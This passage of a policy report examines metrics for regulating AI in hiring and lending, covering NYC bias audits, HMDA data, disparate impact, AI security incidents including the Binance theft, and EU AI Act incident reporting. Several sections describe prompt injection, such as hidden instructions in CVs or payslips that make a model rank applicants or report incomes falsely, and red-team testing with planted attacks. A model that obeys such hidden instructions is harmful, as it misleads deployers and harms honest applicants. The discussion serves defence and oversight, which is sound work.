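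Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. This may be rational, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that cites the published ratio could cost far more.

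### How the figures lost their meaning

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit can contain 23 ratios and is included in that 53% if just one is below 0.8, so the finding contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to. They concluded that the results, whether high or low, were often uninterpretable.

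One reason is that employers can rely on data pooled from all users of the same provider's tool. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data, but the rules set no minimum share, and the other employers may be hiring for quite different jobs. Suppose nine employers together select 50% of 4,500 applicants from group A and 48% of 4,500 from group B, while a tenth employer selects 50% of its 500 applicants from group A but only 30% of its 500 from group B. The pooled rates are 50% and 46.2%, a much smaller gap than the tenth employer's own.

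| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine employers | 2,250 of 4,500 | 2,160 of 4,500 | 0.96 |
| Tenth employer | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Pooled audit | 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,310 of 5,000 | 0.92 |

All ten can publish a ratio of 0.92. Something similar may have happened in practice. Gerchick and colleagues found that several large companies using HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, reported identical results.

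Missing demographic data was an even bigger problem. Applicants do not have to give their sex or ethnicity, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer them. As a result, 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they included. In the city's own example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84, but another 250 people have not given their details. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

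Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such extremes are unlikely. When they applied this method to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing people belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else. Even then, the published ratio is too uncertain for an applicant to rely on.

An auditor may use test data if an employer has too little data of its own, but the city has set no standards for test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Those scores are unrelated to the tool, so the resulting ratios cannot reveal any bias in it.

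Auditors may also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish its size and selection rate. The aim was to avoid unreliable ratios for tiny groups, but a minimum number of people would do this better than a percentage. Under the 2% rule, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 in a pool of 100,000 applicants but must include a group of ten in a pool of 500.

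### Enforcement by complaint

The city has mostly waited for complaints. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which people who never received a notice are unlikely to know. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

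DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a consulting firm that sells bias audits, reports that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But DCWP declined to look for violations proactively or to study why so few people complain. This could change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement, and that the mayor has increased its budget and staff. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

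The law has had some effect despite little enforcement. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefited is unclear, because nobody has to publish the same ratios for human recruiters.

### One record for every mortgage application

HMDA originally required lenders to report totals by neighbourhood. In 1988, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used such totals to show that local banks made five times as many home loans in white areas as in comparable Black ones. The totals could not show whether banks had refused Black applicants or never received their applications. In 1989, Congress required lenders to report each application separately, including the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision.

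Roughly 5,000 lenders now send these records to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in a typical year, all in one format, and the government publishes a version without names, addresses or credit scores. The records include the loan amount, the interest rate, the reason for any refusal and, for many loans, the automated underwriting software's recommendation, which regulators can compare with the lender's decision.

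Regulators use the data mainly to decide which lenders to examine, and sometimes in court. In 2023, City National Bank agreed to pay more than $31 million to settle a Justice Department claim that it had avoided lending in Black and Hispanic areas of Los Angeles. The department pointed out that other lenders received over six times as many applications from those areas. A bank's refusal rate would not reveal this kind of discrimination, because it covers only people who applied.

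Researchers have used the same records to study refusals, and their results show why refusal rates alone cannot prove discrimination. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Munnell, Tootell and colleagues found that lenders refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. They then asked the lenders for 38 further facts about each applicant, such as credit history. Accounting for these facts reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8.

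The dispute returned in 2021, when Martinez and Kirchner of the news site The Markup published *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*. Their analysis of more than two million applications found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Lenders objected that it left out credit scores, which the public file does not contain. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) used confidential records that include them. It found that differences in credit scores, debt and similar factors explained most of the gap, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. This does not settle the dispute, because credit scores may themselves reflect past discrimination.

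Each record costs small lenders more to report than it costs large ones. When the CFPB expanded the list of fields in 2015, it estimated yearly costs of a few thousand dollars for a small, simple lender and several hundred thousand for a large one. Congress exempted many small lenders from the new fields in 2018. In 2020, the CFPB raised the reporting threshold from 25 mortgages a year to 100, but a federal court struck down the change two years later. A higher threshold exempts more small lenders, but it can leave rural areas, where small banks make many of the loans, with little data.

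### Why one law produced usable figures

| | Local Law 144 | HMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of report | Totals for each group, often pooled across employers | One record per application |
| Coverage | Employers that consider their own tool in scope | Lenders above a size threshold |
| Format | Each employer posts its own document | One file format and one federal collection |
| Verification | An auditor whom the employer or provider hires; few checks by the city | Automatic checks, and examiners who compare samples with loan files |
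| Use | Mostly research on the law itself | Choosing lenders to examine, court cases and research |

Whether companies report individual records or only summary figures probably matters most. A regulator with one record per application could split our lender's applicants by income and see that the gap disappears within each income band. A regulator with only the impact ratio would have to ask the lender for a breakdown, and the lender could choose whichever one made it look best.

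HMDA also handles missing data better. If someone applies in person and declines to state their race, the lender must record it from observation or surname. This is crude and some applicants will resent it, but it leaves fewer gaps in the data. Regulators also punish lenders that evade the duty. In 2023, the CFPB fined Bank of America $12 million because hundreds of its loan officers had recorded applicants as declining to answer questions they were never asked.

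The comparison is a little unfair to New York, because mortgages are standard products and bank examiners were already visiting many lenders, while a city department had to start from nothing with employers of every kind. But several remedies do not depend on the industry. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by its purpose, so the law would cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file audits with the regulator in a standard, machine-readable format, and that the regulator keep old audits, since some employers replaced their first audit with the second at the same web address.

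### The dispute over disparate impact

Group figures matter in American law largely because of *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a rule that ignores race and sex can still be illegal if it harms one group much more than another and either the company cannot justify it or a less harmful alternative would serve equally well. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. It is especially relevant to AI because a model can disadvantage a group even if no one intends it and the model never receives data on ethnicity.

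The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to seek the repeal of rules that rely on disparate impact. In April 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the main US law against discrimination in lending. Most of the about 64,500 comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the CFPB reads the law's phrase "on the basis of" as excluding the effects of an action. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement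 Standards* notes that courts may disagree.

According to the executive order, the doctrine pushes companies to consider race and balance their numbers to avoid lawsuits. There is some evidence for this. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough and it feared a lawsuit. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination. Our lender could face the same temptation. If its ratio slipped to 0.79 and a regulator fined everyone below 0.80, the cheapest solution would be to approve 63 more people from group B, whoever they were.

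Defenders reply that the doctrine does not require equal numbers, because a company can justify a gap. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, but said that a statistical gap alone is not enough to prove one. A company can also respond to a gap without considering anyone's race. If a hiring tool marks people down for a career break that has no bearing on the job, the employer can remove that factor for every applicant. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the new rule disables the CFPB's fair-lending enforcement.

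The objection is much stronger against a pass mark than against a duty to report. HMDA has required lenders to record race for more than three decades without specifying whom they must approve, and the new lending rule leaves that duty in place. But the figures will probably have less effect. *The Fair Lending Model* found that lenders test for bias mainly because of federal examinations, and examiners who must look for intent have less reason to follow up a gap between racial groups.

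Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, which gives New York employers an incentive to hide a bad audit. A legislature could weaken that incentive by barring plaintiffs from using a reported ratio as their only evidence. This would make it harder for some victims of discrimination to sue, but the current rules do not help them much either if the employer never publishes the ratio.

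## Which security metrics to require

A regulator can rely on error rates and impact ratios only if nobody has tampered with the system that produced them. Security reports should also cover AI tools that attackers use to reach other targets. In October 2026, hackers used an AI tool belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as a step in stealing about $6.3 billion.

### Attacks on or through an AI system

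If a thief copies our lender's customer database from a badly protected server, the lender has suffered an ordinary data breach. The lender uses AI, but the theft had nothing to do with it. An AI security incident is one in which the attacker targets an AI system or uses it as a route. There are five main kinds:

- *Corrupted training data*: someone adds or changes examples that a model learns from, so that it later makes mistakes that suit them.
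- *Instructions hidden in inputs*: a document contains text that a language model treats as a command.
- *Theft of the model*: someone copies the model's files, or sends it many queries and builds an imitation from the answers.
- *Leakage of personal data through outputs*: the model reveals details about people in its training data or in files it can read.
- *Misuse of a tool's permissions*: someone gets an AI tool to take an action that the tool may take but the attacker may not.

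One incident can involve several of these. For example, instructions hidden in a payslip could cause a model to reveal other customers' records. Deployers should therefore report separately how the attacker got in and what the attacker achieved.

General cybersecurity forms do not make these distinctions well. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA began asking in November 2026 whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. A company could choose "hacking" for both a stolen model and a stolen customer list.

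### The Binance theft

Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length, and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds details of the response.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Binance noticed |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who worked on the exchange's wallets, downloaded a tampered developer tool | The infection; it replaced the computer and reset A's credentials |
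| September | Engineer B downloaded malware during a fake job interview | Apparently nothing, because the malware evaded its security software |
| 20 October | The attackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of A and a third engineer, C | Apparently nothing |
| 29 October, 20:05 UTC | The thefts began, and 233 million units of the currency XRP left in four minutes | An internal alert about large transfers |
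| 29 October, 23:56 UTC | The last unauthorised transfer took place | It was already trying to cut off the attackers |

The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance hack, and North Korea denies the accusation. Most of the attack was conventional. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the exchange's AI tool was the only new element. It is unclear whether the attackers tricked the tool's model or just used permissions the tool already had.

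Binance could have reported the infected laptop as early as June, but it was a single machine that had already been replaced, so the incident would have looked minor. It became clear only later that the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. If Binance had noticed the AI incident on 20 October, the day it happened, a 24-hour rule would have produced a report by 21 October, eight days before the theft, and the regulator could have warned other exchanges. But a shorter deadline would have made almost no difference, because a reporting clock starts when a company learns of an event, and Binance could not realistically have notified the regulator before the evening of 29 October.

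Binance's first public explanation was incomplete. Its *Security Incident Update*, dated 30 October, pointed to one engineer's compromised laptop and reported that partners had frozen about $3 billion. Four days later, the company described the second engineer and the AI tool. By then, the frozen amount was about $2.85 billion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The early notice was still useful to customers and to supervisors such as Abu Dhabi's financial regulator, which was in close contact with the company, as Ata reports in *FSRA confirms close engagement with Binance following security breach*. Companies need to be able to correct a first report without being penalized for the error.

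Binance's tool would probably not count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, because Annex III does not list tools that help software engineers. A security rule limited to high-risk systems would therefore not have covered it. Our lender's regulator should ask about every AI tool that can access the credit model, its data or the accounts that pay out loans.

### Existing deadlines

Many deployers already have to report some security incidents under general laws. In the EU, these include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the cybersecurity directive NIS2 and, for financial firms, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires disclosure to investors, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).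 The table gives the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and SEC rules as originally adopted, so companies should check for amendments.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data, to the data protection authority | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, to a national cybersecurity body | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month later |
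| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their supervisor | A "major" computer-related incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware, then an update and a final report |
| CIRCIA (pending) | Critical-infrastructure organisations, to CISA | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing that the incident occurred; 24 hours after a payment |
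| SEC | Companies listed in the US, to the public | An incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement |

CISA proposed its CIRCIA incident-reporting rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, Mascellino reports. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule that was more consistent with other federal requirements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says the government has given "a lot of attention" to making it consistent, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

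The EU has the same problem of overlapping duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, where a company could file one report under several laws. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and limit it to breaches that put people at high risk. These changes are in a separate bill from the AI Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. The bill allows at least 18 months after it takes effect to set up the portal, so the portal cannot be open in December 2026. The 72-hour deadline remains unless legislators adopt the change.

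The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. The SEC deadline starts running only when the company decides that an incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay but has some leeway. DORA allows less, because its 24-hour limit runs from when the firm becomes aware of the incident.

### Attacks that trigger no report

Most of these laws were written with leaks and outages in mind, but an attack on an AI system may cause neither. Suppose job applicants hide instructions in their CVs that make the employer's screening model rank them above better candidates. No personal data has leaked and the model has kept running, so the employer would normally owe no notice under any of the five rules, even though honest applicants have lost interviews.

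The GDPR covers the unlawful alteration of personal data as well as leaks, so if an intruder changed income figures in our lender's database, the lender might have to report it. But an applicant who submits a doctored document has not broken into anything or altered the lender's records, so the GDPR probably would not require a report.

Under these rules, a lender may also not have to report the theft of a model unless the model reveals personal data or the loss is very large. The lender still has its copy and can keep working, while the thief can study the model in private to find out which false details will get a loan approved. If an attacker corrupts the training data, the attack may have happened at the provider months earlier, and the lender sees only some odd decisions.

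DORA covers damage to data integrity, so it should cover more of these cases, but it applies only to major incidents at financial firms. The AI Act's serious-incident test may cover an attack that leads to a breach of fundamental-rights law. For hospitals, employers and public bodies, a regulator would need to ask specifically about attacks that changed decisions.

### Why a low incident count may be a bad sign

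The number of incidents is the easiest metric to request but one of the hardest to interpret, because deployers that look harder find more, as hospitals do with blood clots. If our lender detects only 20% of attacks and reports three in a year, it suffered about 15. A competitor that detects 90% and reports nine suffered about 10.

Companies may also keep quiet about attacks that they do detect. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed US companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, compared with 0.7% after a disclosed one. Amir, Levi and Livne concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Part of the difference could be investors' reaction to the concealment itself, and the study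 cannot include attacks that nobody revealed.

Counts of attacks that a company stopped are also a poor measure of security. Binance said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. That number could reflect good defences, heavy targeting or a broad definition of a threat, and stopping those 57 did not make up for the losses from the one attack that succeeded.

The numbers of people and decisions affected are more informative than the number of incidents, since one incident may involve six decisions and another 6,000. Deployers should report how many decisions each attack involved and how many would have been different without it. They should also state how they found the affected cases.

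### Detection and containment times

*Time to detection* runs from the intrusion until the deployer notices it. *Time to containment* runs from then until the attacker can do no further harm. The Binance case shows how much the time to detection depends on the chosen starting point. Binance noticed the attack nine days after the misuse of the AI tool, and between four and eight weeks after the infection of Engineer B's computer. If Binance counted from the first stolen coin, it could report a matter of minutes or hours.

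A regulator should therefore ask for the dates of the first known intrusion, the first misuse of an AI system, the first harm, detection and containment. It can then calculate the intervals between these dates the same way for every company.

Containment needs an equally strict definition. It should be timed to when the attacker loses access, rather than when the company first reacts. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop all the unauthorised transfers, and it had to create new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations, AsiaOne reports. The last transfer took place 3 hours and 51 minutes after the first. Deployers can also time containment in drills. If our lender needs six hours to disconnect its document-reading model from customer accounts, the regulator can learn about the delay before any attack.

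Average detection times also leave out attacks that nobody detected. Suppose deployer X catches four of ten attacks, all within two days, and deployer Y catches nine of ten, with a median of 12 days. X looks at least six times as fast, even though it missed six attacks that may still be under way.

Detection time also depends on the attacker's behaviour. In *M-Trends 2025*, the security firm Mandiant put the median time that intruders went undetected in 2024 at 11 days. It was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, and 26 days when another outside party raised the alarm. A company's median could therefore fall because it suffered more ransomware attacks, even if it got no better at detecting intruders.

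The best remedy is to plant attacks, because the total number of attacks is then known, unlike with an incident count. An independent tester could submit 20 applications with hidden instructions, without telling the staff who monitor the model. If the lender catches 14, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. With 100 planted attacks and 70 caught, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. Real attackers may be more inventive than the tester, so the measured rate is probably higher than the lender's detection rate for real attacks.

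### Weaknesses and access before an attack

Regulators that want to prevent attacks need metrics that companies can report before one happens. Three candidates are the number of known weaknesses left unfixed, the number of AI tools with access to sensitive systems, and the results of independent tests.

A count of unfixed weaknesses also depends on how hard the lender looks, so the lender should report how many systems it checked. It should also report how serious each weakness is and how long it has been open. Some weaknesses, such as a language model's tendency to follow instructions in the documents it reads, may have no complete fix. For these, the lender should describe what limits the damage, such as a rule that a person must approve every payment.

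Access is the metric most relevant to Binance. Suppose our lender uses 25 AI tools, and six of them (24%) can read customer records or change loan decisions. If the lender adds 25 harmless translation tools, the share falls to 12% although the risk has not changed. The regulator should ask for the number of tools with this kind of access and a list showing what each tool can read, change or approve, and whether a person has to confirm the action.

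Even that list might not have exposed Binance's problem. The attackers used the AI tool to take over engineers' computers, which gave them a route to the wallets. A list of the tool's direct permissions could have shown that it had no access to any wallet. Deployers should also trace what an attacker could reach through the machines and accounts that a tool controls. This takes a lot of work, and Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that it is hard to restrict developers' laptops without getting in the way of their work. A regulator could require this tracing only for the few systems where a breach would do the most damage.

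Independent test results are only useful if they state how many attempts the testers made. Suppose a hidden instruction works 2% of the time. That sounds safe, but an attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Testers should report the success rate for one attempt and for a larger fixed number of attempts, such as 50, and how much they knew about the system. The lender should repeat the test when it changes the model or gives the model new permissions.

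### Whether notification laws reduce harm

The best-known evidence comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their data. States adopted these laws in different years, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not, using identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

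That is a modest benefit, and the true effect could be larger or smaller. The data cover only victims who complained, and breach letters may lead more people to check their accounts and complain, which would hide part of the reduction. But states that passed these laws may have taken other steps against fraud at the same time, which could explain some of the reduction.

The result also applies only partly to AI incidents. A person who learns that their card number was stolen can cancel the card, but a job applicant who learns that someone manipulated a ranking can do little except ask for a new decision. The study also measured the effect of notices to the public, while a confidential report has to work by helping the regulator warn other deployers or force a repair. The 6.1% figure doesn't measure how well that works. The gap in existing law is a stronger reason to require such reports than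 the evidence that they prevent harm.

### An attack that affects 600 decisions

Our lender uses a language model to read payslips and pass each applicant's income to the credit model. On 21 March, an employee notices that a payslip shows €1,900 a month but the system recorded €3,400. The payslip contains a hidden instruction for the model to report the higher figure. The lender switches to reading payslips by hand within five hours.

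The lender's first report, on 22 March, covers 40 suspicious applications since 14 March. The lender then searches its stored documents and finds that the first altered payslip arrived on 3 March. Over 19 days, the hidden text affected 600 of about 8,360 applications, or 7%. Most of the 600 came through two loan brokers. The lender reruns all 600 with the correct incomes. The decision stays the same in 420 cases, but in the other 180 the lender had approved people it would otherwise have refused.

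As with the faulty data feed, this would barely have shown up in the quarterly figures, because the 180 extra approvals raise the approval rate by only 0.45 percentage points. No customer data leaked and the system never stopped, so the GDPR probably does not require a notice.

If the lender is a bank, DORA may require it to report the attack to its supervisor. An incident that affects a critical service is major if it passes two of several thresholds. This one passed the duration threshold because it lasted longer than 24 hours. The 600 applicants are far below the threshold for customers affected (10% of those who use the service, or 100,000). That leaves the cost threshold, which is €100,000. If 15% of the 180 borrowers default, as in the lender's random sample of refused applicants, 27 loans of €6,000 will be lost. The loss is then €162,000 and the incident is probably major. If the bank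 expects to recover half the money, the loss is €81,000 and the incident probably isn't major. Whether the supervisor hears about the attack would then depend on how much debt the bank expects to collect, which has little to do with how serious the weakness was.

An AI-specific report would avoid this by stating that 600 decisions were affected and 180 of them changed, that detection came 18 days after the first attack, and that containment took five hours. The supervisor could then ask other lenders that use the same document reader to search for similar text.

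### What to publish

Some of this information would help the next attacker, so the regulator should receive more than the public does:

| Confidential report | Public summary |
|---|---|
| The hidden text and how it got past the lender's checks | Someone hid instructions in documents |
| The model's name and version, until its provider has fixed the weakness | The model read payslips for loan decisions |
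| The brokers' names and the affected application numbers | 600 decisions affected, 180 of them changed |
| Exact times, logs and weaknesses that remain open | The attack lasted 19 days and the lender has contained it |
| Detailed results of independent tests | Whether the lender has had an independent test since |

The lender should tell the 180 borrowers directly, because some may have loans they cannot afford and may not know what the broker did. The provider and other deployers of the same model should also get the technical details at once, even while the public summary stays vague.

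Customers cannot avoid a careless lender if the regulator keeps its name secret. The regulator could delay technical details until the provider has repaired the model, but set a date after which it publishes the rest. For smaller incidents, it could publish totals for the whole industry, such as the number of decisions that hidden instructions changed in a year. In the US, organisations that report to CISA voluntarily can already have their information protected from disclosure, which may encourage them to report. Companies that are required to report need less encouragement, so the case for keeping their reports secret depends on the harm that publication could do.

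## Which incidents to report, how fast and on what form

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Our lender must tell both its software supplier and the authority, and if the supplier does not respond, the lender takes over the supplier's duties.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these reports. The Commission released a draft and a reporting form on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version was due to apply from August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Commission does not appear to have published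 it by early December 2026, so companies still have only the draft.

The Digital Omnibus postponed only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has probably applied since August 2026, like the provider's duty to monitor its system. But it will have little effect before December 2027, when the deployer's own duty to report starts.

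### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how serious each must be:

| Harm | How the draft interprets it |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment, and a hospital stay |
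| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or essential records are lost for good |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, the owner can no longer use it as intended, and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price |

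The malfunction can be ordinary. The draft's examples include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. A malfunction counts as causing the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it.

Indirect causes count too, so a lender cannot avoid a report by pointing out that a loan officer made the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and the lender then refuses the loan. But the draft excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors. If staff typed in the wrong incomes, the lender could argue that it had no AI incident to report.

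For our lender, only the breach of rights is likely to matter, since a refused loan rarely injures anyone or damages property. But a wrong refusal does not necessarily breach fundamental rights. If a bug causes the lender to refuse 500 qualified applicants at random, the lender may not have discriminated against anyone, and Article 73 might not require a report.

Other reporting laws narrow the duty further. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it reports only breaches of rights under the AI Act. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices, so a death caused by a diagnostic tool is reported under device law. The draft applies the limit to credit scoring because financial firms already report under DORA, the EU's law on their computer security. But it confusingly treats the scoring systems themselves as "financial entities".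 Our lender's supplier is a software company and may have no duties under DORA. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's form has a field for parallel reports under other laws. This should help authorities match two notices about the same event.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it must report to the EU's AI Office. If the lender's document reader were a high-risk system of this kind, its provider would report to the AI Office, and the national authority that supervises the lender might have to rely on the lender to notify it.

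### Deadlines and evidence

A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm or probably did. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it has not established this by then. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2-day limit also applies to a *widespread infringement*, which is roughly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. Under the draft, the breach must also qualify as a serious incident.

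The limits of 10 and 15 days are much longer than the 24 or 72 hours common in security laws, but a provider may need the time to find out whether its model was at fault. If it cannot finish within the limit, it may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete version, but the EU's rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models require an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A regulator of deployers should adopt the same requirements, because a company has little reason to complete a report once the authority has stopped asking about it.

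After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The draft counts software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and edited logs as possible alterations. The Act does not require the company to wait for permission, so our lender or its supplier can save a copy of the model and its logs, send the notice and repair the fault the same day. Companies that misread the rule as a duty to wait could delay urgent repairs. The authority has seven days to act on a report, and in that time the lender would run about 3,080 more applications through a faulty model.

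### What the deployer must do

A deployer must report a serious incident "immediately", which the European Commission interprets to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer counts as unable to reach it, and the provider's duties under Article 73 pass to the deployer.

The lender can carry out some of those duties, by counting the people it refused and stopping its use of the model, but it cannot inspect the model's code or repair it. Its contract should therefore name someone at the software company who will answer within a day, and give the lender access to the logs and version history needed for an investigation.

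The 24 hours also start late, because they run from when the lender has identified a *serious* incident. A lender that takes three weeks to investigate a complaint gets three extra weeks. A regulator could instead count the 24 hours from when the deployer confirms that a fault has changed decisions, even if it doesn't yet know how many or whether the law was broken. This would produce some notices about trivial faults, but a first notice can be very short.

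### Whether one deployer can see a large-scale violation

The draft limits reports about fundamental rights to violations "on a large scale" but gives no number. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity and a credit model that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission argues that without the limit, authorities would receive reports that require no action. That risk is real, because if 50 lenders each found 120 wrongful refusals in a quarter and reported every one separately, the authority would receive 6,000 notices.

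A single deployer may be too small to detect a large-scale violation. Suppose an update to a credit model raises the refusal rate from 40% to 50% for people whose names come from a certain region. They make up 1% of applicants.

| | Applicants from the group in a quarter | Usual refusals | Refusals after the update | Increase in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small lender with 2,000 applications | 20 | 8 | 10 | 0.9 |
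| Our lender | 400 | 160 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 50 small lenders combined | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 6.5 |

Our lender could detect the change after one quarter if it compared refusals by the origin of applicants' names. Each of the 50 small lenders sees only two extra refusals, which it cannot distinguish from chance and would not call a large-scale violation. None of them therefore has anything to report, even though 100 people have been refused a loan because of the update.

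The regulator should therefore judge the scale of an incident across everyone who uses the same model. Deployers could send counts of refusals for each group to the provider or the authority, which would add them up. Lenders would first need a lawful way to collect data on ethnicity.

A deployer can also find a violation without statistics. If our lender discovers that the model subtracts points for a postcode, one applicant's file is enough to show that every applicant who lives there is affected. A good rule would require a notice when the deployer finds either a clear statistical pattern or a cause that must affect a whole group, however few cases it has seen.

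### Actual harm or near misses too

Suppose the lender's model refuses 60 people because it uses the wrong exchange rate for foreign incomes, and an employee notices before the refusal letters go out. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Article 73 does not require the lender to report it, even though another lender with the same model may have nobody checking its decisions.

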